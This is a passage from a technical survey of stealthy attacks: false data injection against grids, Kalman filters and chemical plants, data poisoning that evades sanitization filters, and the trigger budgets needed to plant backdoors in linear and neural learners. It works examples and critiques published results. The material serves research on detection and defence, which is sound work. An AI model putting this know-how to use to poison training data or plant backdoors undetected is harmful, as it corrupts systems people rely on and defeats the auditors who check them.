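Take a single state with variance 1 and a single sensor whose noise also has variance 1. All distributions are bell curves, and the attacker adds independent noise of variance v. The two terms are then

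I = ½ ln(1 + 1/(1 + v)) and KL = ½(v/2 − ln(1 + v/2))

Without an attack, each reading carries 0.347 nats (natural-log units) of information about the state.

| Added noise v | Information lost (nats) | Rise in squared estimation error | KL per reading | Readings for 5% false alarms and 5% misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.023 | 5% | 0.0006 | about 9,100 |
| 0.2 | 0.044 | 10% | 0.0023 | about 2,400 |
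| 0.4 | 0.077 | 20% | 0.0088 | about 650 |
| 1 | 0.144 | 50% | 0.047 | about 130 |

Going from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the information loss by about 77% and the divergence almost fourfold, close to the linear and quadratic growth derived earlier.

The estimation error in the table is for an operator who doesn't know about the attack and keeps using the best estimate for clean data, which is half the reading. At v = 0.2, his mean squared error rises from 0.5 to 0.55. If he knew about the added noise and trusted the readings less, he could only reduce the error to 0.545. Most of the damage comes from the noise itself, so detecting the attack removes little of the damage unless the operator can also restore the clean readings.

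The 2017 paper by Sun and colleagues shows that when λ = 1, the two terms add up to a single KL divergence, which measures how far the attacked system is from one whose readings look normal but are independent of the state. In the one-sensor example, added noise can reduce this sum from 0.347 to no less than 0.25. An attacker who could overwrite the readings with plausible but unrelated values would bring it to zero, destroying all the information the readings carry about the state without being visible. This is consistent with the Cauchy–Schwarz bound, because the bound covers averages of what the auditor can see, while the harm here is to the relationship between the readings and a state that the operator never sees.

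The weight λ was needed because equal weighting gave high detection rates in simulations. Sun and colleagues tested larger weights on standard model grids with 14, 30 and 118 nodes. As λ rose, the probability of detection fell roughly in proportion to log λ over a moderate range, and the operator recovered information more slowly. They also proved that a large enough λ brings the probability of detection below any chosen level, though their bound was more than ten times too high in places.

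The formula for the optimal attack in these results is correct only at λ = 1. In the one-sensor example with λ = 2, it gives v = 0.5 and an objective of 0.2823, but v = 0.618 gives 0.2803. With one sensor, the error only attaches the wrong λ to a point on the frontier, but the simulated curves for many sensors may understate what an attacker can achieve.

The other problem makes the attacker look stealthier than he is. The simulated operator raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio for one snapshot of the grid reaches 2. For a very weak attack the ratio stays near 1, so the alarm almost never sounds, whether or not there is an attack. An operator who set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate would flag at least 5% of attacked snapshots, and could combine the evidence from thousands of snapshots.

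### ε-stealthiness and the Kalman filter

A grid snapshot covers a single moment, but many control systems use a Kalman filter to track a state as it changes. The filter predicts the next reading, then uses the prediction error, called the innovation, to correct its estimate. In normal operation, the innovations are independent draws from a bell curve of known spread.

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, considered an attacker who replaces the commands sent to a linear system but does not tamper with its sensors. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector with a miss rate below a fixed limit can have a false-alarm rate that falls faster than about e^(−εk) over k time steps. Here ε is a rate of evidence, not the poison fraction. An ε-stealthy attack must keep the long-run KL divergence of the readings at or below ε per time step.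 This condition is also sufficient if the readings are ergodic, meaning that their long-run averages settle to their expected values.

For a system with one output, they prove that an ε-stealthy attack can raise the filter's squared prediction error by at most δ − 1, in units of the normal innovation variance, where δ is the solution of

δ = 2ε + 1 + ln δ

that is at least 1. With N outputs, the limit is N times the value of δ − 1 at ε/N.

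The proof has three steps:

1. Because the sensors are honest, the variance of the innovations equals the filter's squared prediction error plus the sensor noise. Any extra error therefore shows up in full as extra innovation variance.
2. Among all sequences of innovations with a given variance, independent bell-curve draws have the smallest divergence from normal operation. If the variance is δ times normal, that divergence is ½(δ − 1 − ln δ) per step.
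3. Setting this equal to ε and solving for δ gives the bound.

| Evidence per step, ε | Largest extra error, δ − 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 0.065 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 3.5 |

For small ε the limit is about 2√ε, which is the square-root law again. For large ε the limit grows in proportion to ε. The single grid sensor follows the same equation, so a 10% rise in the variance of its readings corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.0023.

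At ε = 0, the attacker can't reduce the filter's accuracy. For ε above zero, Bai and colleagues show that an attacker can reach the limit exactly if the system is right-invertible, which roughly means that suitable commands can produce any sequence of outputs. For other systems, the true limit may be lower. The attacker needs to know the system's parameters and the genuine commands, but also knowing the state doesn't raise the limit.

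They also split the divergence per step into two parts, both of which an auditor can check. One is how far the distribution of a single innovation is from its normal bell curve. The other is how well past innovations predict the next one. In normal operation, they don't predict it at all. An operator who checks only the spread of the innovations will miss this predictability.

### Systems that can be driven arbitrarily far unseen

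An attack with a fixed ε above zero only delays detection. At ε = 0.0023 per step and one independent reading per second, an operator can reach 5% false alarms and 5% misses in about 40 minutes. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (Khazraei and Pajic, 2023) therefore uses a stricter standard, under which the attack must stay hidden from every possible detector for the whole run, however long it lasts. This means that the total divergence, rather than the divergence per step, has to stay small.

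This standard would force the damage per step from a steady disturbance towards zero as the run gets longer. But Khazraei and Pajic prove that an attacker can still drive some systems arbitrarily far from their intended course. The vulnerable systems are unstable on their own but stable under feedback control. Two nearly identical starting states move ever further apart without the controller, as with a pole balanced on its end, but converge when it is running.

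An attacker who controls the sensors can report false readings that describe a run the system could really have had from a slightly different start. Feedback makes that run converge quickly to a normal one, so the readings soon contain almost no further evidence of the attack. Meanwhile, the real system gets no accurate feedback about the gap between it and the reported run, and its own instability widens that gap.

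Suppose the attack shifts the average innovation by 0.1 standard deviations in the first step, and the shift halves with each step after that. The total KL divergence never exceeds 0.0067, however long the attack runs. By Pinsker's inequality, the false-alarm and miss rates of any test sum to at least 0.94. If the gap between the real and reported states starts at 0.1 and grows by 10% per step, it reaches almost 1,400 after 100 steps, unless the system hits a physical limit first.

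This doesn't contradict the bound for the Kalman filter, which depends on sensors that haven't been tampered with and so reveal any extra prediction error. Here the attacker controls the sensors, and the filter's estimates look normal while the real state drifts away. The main results assume that the attacker controls every sensor, so an independent one that responds to the unstable motion could expose the attack.

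Better control can make a system more vulnerable to attack. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, studied controllers that use cameras as well as ordinary sensors, such as one that keeps a car in its lane. They found that a system is more vulnerable when its state diverges faster without control, which increases the damage, and settles faster under control, which erases the evidence sooner. The attacker must supply images that correspond to a believable false position. These can differ greatly from the real images, so a check that looks only for small alterations could miss the attack.

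The closest parallel in machine learning is probably a model retrained on data shaped by its own decisions. A fixed training set has no such feedback loop.

### Process plants and uncoordinated attackers

*Optimal Construction of Data Injection Attacks on Process Systems* (Ye and Tang, 2025) applies the weighted approach to chemical plants. It measures disruption by the KL divergence of the plant's long-run states and state estimates from normal, and detectability by the KL divergence of its sensor readings from normal. The attacker maximises disruption minus λ times detectability.

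Measured this way, doubling a small attack quadruples both disruption and visibility, so disruption doesn't outgrow visibility. The trade-off depends on r, the ratio of how strongly noise in a given sensor affects the plant to how strongly it shows in the reading. For a single sensor, disruption is about r² times visibility when the noise is weak and about r times when it is strong. The attacker does best with unlimited noise if λ is below r, and with no attack if λ is above r². A finite optimal attack exists only between these values, and Ye and Tang derive this same range.

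The simulated system was two chemical reactors in series, each with a concentration sensor and a temperature sensor. Raising λ from 6 to 7 sharply reduced both disruption and detection. Above about 11, disruption barely changed, but detection kept falling. The two sensors on each reactor had nearly identical trade-off curves, but the first reactor's sensors gave the attacker a better trade-off than the second's. An operator could use such a comparison to decide which sensors to protect first.

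The detection figures are probably too low. The formula for the attacked readings adds the attacker's noise to readings of an undisturbed plant. But under feedback the attack also disturbs the plant, as intended, and the sensors pick that up, so after the attack has been running for a while the readings vary more than the formula predicts.

Several attackers may also act at once without a common plan. Ye, Esnaola and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, modelled this as a game in which each attacker adds noise to one sensor of a power grid. They considered three versions, which differ in whether each attacker cares about information loss and detection across the whole grid or only at his own sensor. They proved that each version has exactly one equilibrium, in which no attacker can gain by changing only his own noise. The attackers reach it by taking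 turns to adjust their noise.

In simulations on a nine-node grid, the earliest attackers chose their noise while most of the other sensors were still clean, and by the end of the first round the combined divergence was higher than suited their objectives. In the next round they reduced their noise, which gave the operator some information again, and then settled on or near the trade-off curve.

These attackers don't need to send each other messages, but they must observe one another's choices and know the grid's statistics. Otherwise, they may never correct the overshoot. In the version where each attacker considers detection only at his own sensor, the operator can test all the readings together to detect changes in how the sensors vary relative to one another, which separate tests would miss.

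### Unknown models, non-Gaussian noise and imperfect detectors

Most of these results assume that the attacker has an accurate model of the system. In the 2017 paper, Sun and colleagues relaxed this assumption by having the attacker estimate the state's covariances from past data. On average, this attacker does no better on the combined objective than one with exact knowledge, but he approaches that optimum as he gets more data.

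In their 2018 simulations, Sun and colleagues also gave the attacker inaccurate information about the grid's operating point. This consistently reduced the information loss he caused, but it had less effect on detection and in some cases made him harder to detect. A grid operator who keeps the model secret may therefore limit the damage without making an attack easier to detect. Khazraei and Pajic find that in unstable nonlinear systems, by contrast, an attacker with inaccurate information about the system's state can be easier to detect.

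The closed-form results also assume Gaussian distributions. If clean readings instead follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, stretching them to raise the variance by 10% produces a KL divergence of 0.0012, compared with 0.0023 for a Gaussian. An auditor who assumed a Gaussian would overestimate how quickly evidence of the change builds up. Ye and Tang note that nonlinear plants usually have non-Gaussian long-run distributions, and they restrict their analysis to linear approximations near a steady state.

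The KL divergence describes the best possible detector, which normally has to be designed for a known attack. But with one sensor and added Gaussian noise, the same test is best however much noise is added, because the likelihood ratio depends on the data only through the sum of the squared readings. With many sensors, the best test depends on which of them the attacker chose.

Even with one sensor, the operator needs a large enough clean baseline. With 200 trusted readings, the standard error of the normal variance is about 10%, as large as the change caused by added noise of 0.2. Sample sizes calculated from the Chernoff–Stein exponent alone are also too small. For that attack, the calculation gives about 1,300 readings for a 5% false-alarm rate, but an operator who also wants to miss no more than 5% of attacks needs about 2,400.

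## Attacks that optimise damage and detection risk together

For a single sensor or a Kalman filter, a formula gives the damage from any disturbance, but most trained models have no such formula. To find the most harmful data, an attacker has to work out which model each candidate dataset would produce, then weigh the damage against the risk of being caught.

### Poisoning as a two-level problem

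Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, describe poisoning as a game between a leader and a follower. The attacker moves first and chooses the poisoned examples. The learner then trains on the clean and poisoned examples together. The attacker's score is the resulting model's error on clean data:

maximise L(D_clean, θ̂) over D_poison, where θ̂ minimises L(D_clean ∪ D_poison, θ)

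L is the loss and θ denotes the model's parameters. This is called a bilevel problem because one optimisation sits inside another. The poisoned examples affect the attacker's score only by changing θ̂.

The inner problem is easy for simple models. Logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients has a single best θ̂, where the gradient of the training objective is zero. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) replace the inner problem with this condition in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*. The outer problem stays hard because the poisoned features and the parameters multiply each other, and the damage can have many local maxima.

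The damage an attacker can do varies widely between datasets. Costa and colleagues attacked eight, limiting each poisoned feature to its range in the training data but adding no penalty for visibility. When the attacker added points equal to 5% of the clean training set, test accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on breast-cancer diagnosis, 13.2 on forged banknotes and 26.0 on spam. On stock-market direction, where the clean model was right only 51% of the time, even 20% poison lowered accuracy by at most a little over one point.

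### Why pure damage ends at the edge

Suppose the learner only estimates a mean. Clean values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker controls 3% of the data, all placed at one value x between −10 and 10. The estimate shifts by 0.03x, so its squared error rises by 0.0009x². The error is greatest at x = ±10, where the estimate shifts by 0.3. But an auditor who knows the clean distribution can remove every value beyond ±3, which eliminates all of this poison and only about 0.3% of the clean data. An attacker who expects this filter does best at x = 3, with a shift of 0.09.

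The same thing happens in larger problems. Squared error is a bowl-shaped function of the model's parameters, so it has no peak inside the feasible region and, as Guedes-Ayala and colleagues point out, its maximum lies on the boundary. Strictly, this is the boundary of the set of models the attacker can induce, and reaching it usually, but not always, takes extreme data. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, note that an earlier attack on regression produces a few isolated clusters in which every feature and target takes an extreme value.

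The limits on feature values are often arbitrary. Frederickson and colleagues observe that a pixel has a fixed range of brightness, but a word count in an email has no effective upper limit. Without a natural limit, the attacker has to choose one, and that choice determines how he trades damage against visibility.

The most harmful place to insert a point can be in the middle of the data. In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) studied learned indexes, which use regression to predict where a key sits in a sorted database. Their attacker may insert only unused whole numbers between the smallest and largest genuine keys, so a check for extreme values would not find them. They proved that the most harmful single insertion is always right next to a genuine key, because the error within each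 gap between keys is greatest at one end.

### A penalty for outlying points

Frederickson and colleagues subtract a penalty from the attacker's objective:

W − φΛ(x)

W is the damage, Λ(x) measures how much the attack point x looks like an outlier, and φ sets how much the attacker cares about detection. Ideally the attacker would use the auditor's detector as Λ, but he rarely knows what it is, so he has to use a stand-in.

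The experiments adapted an existing attack on LASSO, a form of regression that drops weak features, and tested it on three public tables of emails, credit applications and votes in the US Congress. Each test mixed two attack points with 40 genuine rows from one table, and four outlier detectors ranked all 42. Without the penalty for detectability, three of the four detectors ranked the attack points highest on every table. With the penalty, the attack points almost never ranked highest.

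The penalty in these tests was zero up to a chosen distance from the nearest genuine point and infinite beyond it, so it acted as a hard constraint. Frederickson and colleagues also tried a smooth penalty based on the distance to the third-nearest neighbour. They left this version out of their experiments because that distance changes abruptly as the poisoned point moves, which caused the search to get stuck.

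They measured the damage itself only on artificial data, with 50 genuine points and one attack point, averaged over 50 runs. With no filter, the attack point cut accuracy from 96.1% to 87.8%. With a filter on distance, accuracy fell only to about 94% at thresholds of 1, 3 and 5. The filter may have worked better than these figures indicate, because they appear to have scored accuracy on the poisoned sample, where getting one point in 51 wrong alone lowers accuracy by about two percentage points.

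The filter removed attack points just outside its threshold, but those just inside got through with their full effect. This is a reason to set a strict threshold, but a strict filter will also reject genuine data when real conditions change.

### Constraints set by the filters

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, required every poisoned point to pass the auditor's filters and then maximised damage within that limit. They used five filters, each of which removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The filters looked for points that were:

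- far from the centre of their class;
- far from it along the line joining the two class centres;
- poorly fitted by the model;
- outside the main directions of variation in the data; or
- far from their nearest neighbours.

The learner trained a linear classifier, and the attacker added poison equal to 3% of the clean data.

| Dataset | Test error, clean | Test error, 3% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Enron (spam) | 3% | 24% |
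| IMDB (film reviews) | 12% | 29% |
| Dogfish (photographs) | 1% | 8% |
| MNIST-1-7 (handwritten digits) | 0.7% | almost unchanged |

Koh and colleagues ran the five filters one at a time and took the lowest error as the result, so the Enron and IMDB attacks beat every filter. The attacks they tested from earlier work, which ignored the filters, failed against at least one.

The filters failed for different reasons. A nearest-neighbour check flags isolated points, so it misses poisoned points that sit close together. Removing that check and the one on directions of variation would not have changed the results. The check on distance from the class centre mattered most, because without it the attacker could change the model as much as he liked.

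Koh and colleagues show that if a learner directly minimised its number of mistakes on the training data, 3% poison could lower its accuracy on the clean part of that data by at most 3 points. But minimising mistakes directly is computationally hard, so real classifiers minimise a smoother loss that has no upper limit for any one example. A few badly fitted points can then pull the model a long way, which is why 3% poison can raise error by 21 points.

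The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the test set and the training method. When the learner departed from that method by using a different loss function or making only one pass through the data, the filter on poorly fitted points cut the damage substantially, but the other four filters still failed. Keeping the details of training private therefore gives an auditor some protection, but only if the auditor also checks how well the model fits each point. A human reader might also have caught the poisoned "emails", which were lists of word counts that need not correspond to any grammatical sentence.

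With the class-centre filter in place, stronger regularisation generally made the attack more damaging, even though it limits how far any one example can move the model. A heavily regularised model can't fit the poison and the clean data at once, so it fits the clean data less well.

### A weighted sum, swept from stealth to damage

A hard constraint needs a known filter with a known threshold. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, assume that the attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence. He maximises

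α · damage − (1 − α) · risk

where damage is the model's squared error on clean validation data. At α = 1 he cares only about damage. Lowering α makes him more cautious, and each value gives one attack, so a sweep traces out a trade-off frontier.

The sweep works only if the risk function has the right shape. The squared distance of the poisoned points from the clean regression line is the obvious choice, but it fails. In the example of the mean, it would make damage and risk both proportional to x². Their weighted difference would be too, so the sweep would find only 0 or the edge as the best position, depending on α.

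Carnerero-Cano and colleagues instead multiply two losses. One measures the distance of the poisoned points from the clean line raised by σ, the standard deviation of the clean errors, and the other from the clean line lowered by σ. If every poisoned point lies at the same distance r above the clean line, the risk is

¼(r² − σ²)²

This grows as the fourth power of r, so it eventually overtakes the damage, and the best position moves smoothly outwards as α rises. (They describe the function as penalising points near the bounds of a confidence interval, but by the formula the risk at r = ±σ is zero.)

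The least risky choice is thus to put all the points one standard deviation from the line, on the same side, which still shifts the line. An auditor who plotted the errors might well notice a spike there, but the function does not account for it because it scores only how far points lie from the line, not how their distribution differs from the clean one.

The objectives also need a common scale. In the example of the mean, moving the poison from 1 to 10 raises the squared error by less than 0.1 but raises the risk by about 2,450. Without normalisation, the risk swamps the damage at almost every α:

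| Weight on damage, α | Best x, not normalised | Best x, normalised | Shift in the mean, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.30 |

The normalised columns show the rise in error and the risk, each divided by its largest value in the allowed range. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues saw the same sudden jump in a small regression example before they normalised the two quantities. They divide the risk by its largest value in a pure-damage attack. The largest possible damage is harder to find because they optimise the poison in batches and each batch changes the model, so they divide the damage by the error left by the previous batch.

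As a result, α has no fixed meaning. If the allowed range in the example widens from ±10 to ±100, the best position at α = 0.1 moves from 2.5 to about 24, which any filter would catch. An attack at α = 0.1 on one dataset may be more visible than one at α = 0.3 on another, so comparing attacks requires units that don't depend on the attacker's settings.

A weighted sum can also miss part of the frontier. It finds only the points that a straight line can touch from outside, so it skips any stretch where the curve bends inwards. Hard constraints can reach those points, because the attacker sets a limit on visibility and maximises the damage within it.

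### Defences that did worse than none

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested their attack on four regression datasets: loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The training sets ranged from 253 to 9,868 examples. They attacked linear models on all four datasets and small neural networks on the loan and heart disease data, replacing up to 45% of the training data. They argue that such large fractions are plausible when the data come from many identical sensors that share a vulnerability.

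The experiments tested three defences. TRIM repeatedly fits the model to the subset of points with the lowest errors. Huber regression limits the influence of large errors. SEVER, one of a family of variance-based filters, removes points with unusual gradients. Each defence was measured by the percentage reduction in test error compared with no defence.

| Attacker's weight, α | Result |
|---|---|
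| 1 (damage only) | Most undefended damage. Some defences helped only at low poison fractions, below about 15%, and raised the error above that |
| 0.3 (stealthy, still damaging) | Less undefended damage. The defences generally protected poorly |
| 0.1 (mostly stealth) | Least undefended damage. Most defences made the model worse than no defence |

The neural networks suffered larger errors than the linear models, and on the loan data the defences helped them less.

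The example of the mean shows how a defence can backfire. Suppose 30% of the data is poison, all at x = 1. With no defence, the estimate shifts by 0.30. A TRIM-like rule that keeps the 60% of values closest to the current estimate, recalculates and repeats will settle at 0.84. The rule keeps the poison because it is close to the estimate and discards genuine values on the far side, which pulls the estimate further towards the poison. Even if the rule were set to discard only 30%, the true poison fraction, it would settle at 0.72.

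However, part of the measured harm probably comes from the defences' settings. Because the attacks went up to 45% poison, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set the defences to reject 40% of the data at every poison fraction. At 5% poison, this setting discards at least 37% of the clean examples. The percentages at α = 0.1 also exaggerate the harm, since the undefended error there was relatively small. The experiments show that these defences can do harm when misconfigured, which is a realistic worry because defenders don't know the poison fraction in advance. They provide less evidence about how well-tuned defences would perform.

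### BayesClean

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also propose a defence, BayesClean, that doesn't need trusted data or an estimate of the fraction of poisoned points. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a value and a standard deviation for each input. The standard deviation combines the noise in the data with uncertainty about the fitted line. BayesClean rejects points that are too many standard deviations from their predicted values, and the learner trains on the rest.

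In an artificial example, TRIM began to miss poisoned points at a poison fraction of about 24%, although it was given the number of poisoned points. BayesClean still filtered them out at 30%. On the real datasets, BayesClean was competitive with the other defences when there was little poison and the attack was not stealthy. Once poison exceeded 20–30% of the data, it did better than most of them, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI, a defence that relies on a small set of trusted examples, also did well except on the Boston data, where it had only eight such examples. Neural networks were harder to protect, and defences often made them worse, but BayesClean was competitive in most cases.

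These results are encouraging, but there are several reasons for caution:

- **The attacker never adapted to it.** In the example of the mean, with 30% poison at x = 1, a BayesClean-like rule reduces the shift slightly, from 0.30 to 0.28. If the attacker moves the poison to 0.6, inside the accepted band, the rule raises the shift from 0.18 to 0.41.
- **It rejects a great deal.** In the experiments, it discarded everything more than half a standard deviation from the prediction. For clean bell-curve data that is about 62% of the points, more than the 40% the other defences removed. The method doesn't ask for a poison fraction, but its threshold has a similar effect.
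- **Its warning sign can fail.** The idea is that poison makes the model less certain, so the predicted standard deviation grows. Poison close to the line can do the opposite. With 30% at x = 1, the variance falls from 1 to 0.91.
- **The published rule looks wrong.** It compares the size of the target, |y|, with |μ + cσ|, where μ is the prediction, σ its standard deviation and c the threshold. Read literally, this would reject a point that lies exactly on a sufficiently negative prediction. The intended test is presumably whether |y − μ| is less than cσ.

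### Why a frontier found by search is only a lower bound

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that their problem is strongly NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in general. They adjust the poisoned points step by step until no small change improves the attack. The resulting attack works, but a better one may exist. The greatest possible damage at any level of visibility is therefore at least as high as the damage their search finds.

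The gap can be large. Koh and colleagues attacked the Enron filter with three search methods, using the same poison budget and judging all of them against the same five filters:

| Search method | Test error reached | Time to reach 17% error |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the gradient of the test error | 18.3% | 286 minutes |
| Choose a bad model first, then find data that produce it | 22.5% | 27 seconds |
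| Maximise the training loss as a substitute for test error | 23.7% | 28 minutes |

The first method alone would have put the frontier more than five points too low. The difference was greater on the MNIST-1-7 digits with ten times as much poison, where the gradient method raised the error by 7.5 points, while a specialised method from earlier work by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang raised it by 39.

In some problems, simple searches come close to the best possible attack. For regression on sorted keys, Sato and colleagues could calculate the optimum in small cases. A greedy attack, which adds keys one at a time, choosing the most harmful at each step, achieved at least 93.3% of the optimal error in all 3,000 cases they checked. It can still miss the optimum, because the most harmful single key may not belong to the most harmful pair. With genuine keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the greedy attack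 adds 12 and then 10, which raises the mean squared error from 0.13 to 0.56, while the best pair, 37 and 38, raises it to 0.60.

An auditor who wants a guarantee needs an upper bound, a level of damage that no attack can exceed. Relaxing the attacker's problem can provide one. Costa and colleagues isolate the products of unknowns that make the problem hard, and the solver replaces each product with a simpler region that contains all its possible values. The relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its maximum can't be lower than the true one. If the upper bound is 20% above the damage done by the best attack found, no attack can exceed that damage by more than 20%.

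Their new formulation gave much tighter upper bounds than the standard one within an hour per problem, but proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult, even for logistic regression on datasets of modest size. The bounds also apply only to the damage to an undefended learner. Sato and colleagues did better on a narrower problem, where their upper bounds were never more than 9.2% above the true optimum in the small cases.

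In 2017, Steinhardt and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the damage that poisoning could do to classifiers protected by the two filters based on class centres. The bounds guaranteed that a small amount of poison could do little harm to models trained on MNIST-1-7 or Dogfish. They gave no such guarantee for Enron or IMDB, the datasets on which the attacks that Koh and colleagues later built did the most damage.

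## Few strong poisons or many weak ones

The attacks in the previous section used a fixed number of poisoned points, and the attacker chose only where to put them. An attacker can also choose between a few strong poisons and many weak ones. Ten images with a bold trigger might plant the same backdoor as a thousand with a faint one, and it isn't obvious which set an auditor is more likely to notice.

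### The budget curve

In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) calculated a budget curve that gives the smallest backdoor trigger strength needed to reach a chosen attack success rate at each poison fraction.

The data come from two classes, a source and a target. Each is a bell-shaped cloud in many dimensions, with the same spread but a different centre. The attacker takes a fraction π of the source class, moves each point the same distance in a fixed direction (the trigger) and relabels it as the target class. Since the source class makes up half the data, the poison fraction ε is π/2.

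S is the distance from each class centre to the midpoint between the classes, and A is the distance the trigger moves a point, both measured in standard deviations of the clean data. The best clean classifier is right with probability Φ(S), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the figures below, S is 1.5, which gives a clean accuracy of 93.3%, and the trigger direction is unrelated to the difference between the classes.

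A linear learner gives each point a score, which is a weighted sum of its coordinates plus a constant. It chooses the weights by least squares so that source points score near +1 and target points near −1. The poison then works in three steps:

1. The poisoned points pull the average position of the target class along the trigger direction, by an amount proportional to πA. The learner responds with a negative weight on that direction, also proportional to πA.
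2. A triggered input lies A further along the same direction, so its score falls by an amount proportional to πA².
3. Changing the classification takes a fall of a fixed size, so A must be proportional to π^(−1/2).

When π is small and A is large, the exact result is

success rate = Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · πA²/(πA² + 2))

The trigger succeeds 6.7% of the time without poison, which is the ordinary error rate. With a very strong trigger, the success rate levels off at 98.5%, because natural variation means a few triggered inputs are still classified as the source class.

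### A learner that forms its own features

A neural network can also adapt its internal features to the data. The smallest model that does so adds one squared term to the score:

w·x + (b/2)(u·x)² + c

The direction u is the feature, and b sets how strongly the score responds to it. If u aligns with the trigger, the squared feature of a poisoned point is about A², so the learner gives the squared feature a negative weight proportional to πA². A triggered input also has a squared feature of about A², so its score falls by an amount proportional to πA⁴. The required strength is now proportional to π^(−1/4). The formula for the success rate keeps the same form, with πA⁴/(πA⁴ + 4) as the last factor, and the rate still levels off at 98.5%.

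| Share of the source class poisoned, π | Trigger strength for 90% success, linear learner | Trigger strength for 90% success, feature learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 18.8 |

With 100 times fewer poisons, the trigger must be 10 times stronger against the linear learner but only about 3.2 times stronger against the feature learner. By the same argument, a feature that grew as the k-th power of the displacement would need a trigger strength proportional to π^(−1/(2k)), so an attacker could use an even weaker trigger against a learner that can form sharper features.

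The theory assumes that u is the best direction for detecting the trigger rather than deriving u from training. Seddik and Seddik tested this assumption by training all the parameters together with π at 10%. The learned direction reached 95% of the maximum overlap with the trigger when A was 4, but only 64% when A was 16. They estimate that the squared term dominates once the overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4), which is 56% here, so the overlap for the stronger trigger is only slightly above the threshold. If u is instead fixed at random in many dimensions, it has almost no overlap with the trigger, and the learner behaves like the linear one.

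Their formula implies that a trigger needs a smaller change in a direction where clean data vary little, although they say the opposite. The formula measures displacement in standard deviations, so a direction with twice the natural spread needs twice the raw change. The triggers that need the least change use something that hardly varies in clean data, such as a corner pixel that is almost always black.

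### Why clean accuracy barely moves

Relabelling makes the target label slightly more common, so the learner lowers all its scores a little. It then misclassifies more source points but fewer target points. Because the two classes are symmetric, these changes cancel to first order, and overall accuracy changes only by order π² for both learners.

Seddik and Seddik conclude that the attack leaves a defender no first-order sign to detect, which is true of overall accuracy but not of accuracy within each class. When π is 1%, by their formulas, accuracy falls about 0.28 percentage points below its clean level in the source class and rises by about the same amount in the target class. An auditor would need about 43,000 clean test examples of each class to detect this gap with 5% false alarms and 5% misses, but the gap grows in proportion to π.

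### Experiments on image data

Seddik and Seddik tested the laws on one pair of classes from each of three image collections: the digits 3 and 8 from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For each pair they estimated the class centres and the spread, then drew 10,000 training points from normal distributions with those values. They varied the poisoned share of the source class from 1% to 36%. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 for the linear learner and −1/4 for the feature learner on every dataset.

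These points were synthetic, so they satisfied the theory's main assumption by construction. The agreement confirms the algebra and shows that 10,000 samples are enough for it to apply, but gives little evidence about real images.

The success rates with π at 1% differ greatly between the learners:

| Dataset | Trigger strength (raw units) | Success, linear | Success, feature | Clean accuracy, linear | Clean accuracy, feature |
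|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 15% | 97% | 85% | 97% |
| MNIST | 5 | 59% | 100% | 85% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 33% | 53% | 66% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 42% | 99% | 66% | 71% |

When two classes are normally distributed with the same spread, the best classifier is linear, so adding a squared term shouldn't raise clean accuracy on MNIST from 85% to 97%. The two models must have differed in some other way, which may explain part of the gap in attack success.

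Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network once with its features frozen and once with them free to adapt. The adaptive version needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction on all the datasets. This is better evidence about real networks, although they report no exponents for it.

### The detection boundary for sparse mixtures

On the budget curve, a weaker trigger counts as less visible, but whether an auditor notices also depends on the number of poisons and the size of the dataset. Statisticians have precise results on detecting a few unusual values among many ordinary ones.

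Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, use the contamination model with a standard bell curve for the clean values. The poisoned values follow the same curve shifted by μ. Both the fraction and the shift depend on the number of observations n:

ε = n^(−β) and μ = √(2r log n)

With β between 1/2 and 1, there is more than one poison but fewer than √n, so the attack is hard to detect from the average. It is also hard to detect from the maximum if r is below 1, because the largest of n clean values is about √(2 log n) and a typical poison is less extreme than that.

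Even so, there is a sharp boundary. As n grows, the error rates of the best test sum to nearly 0 if r is above ρ(β) and to nearly 1 if r is below it, where

- ρ(β) = β − 1/2 for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² for β between 3/4 and 1

Kotekal (2021), in *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection*, credits the boundary to Yuri Ingster and Jiashun Jin, who found it independently.

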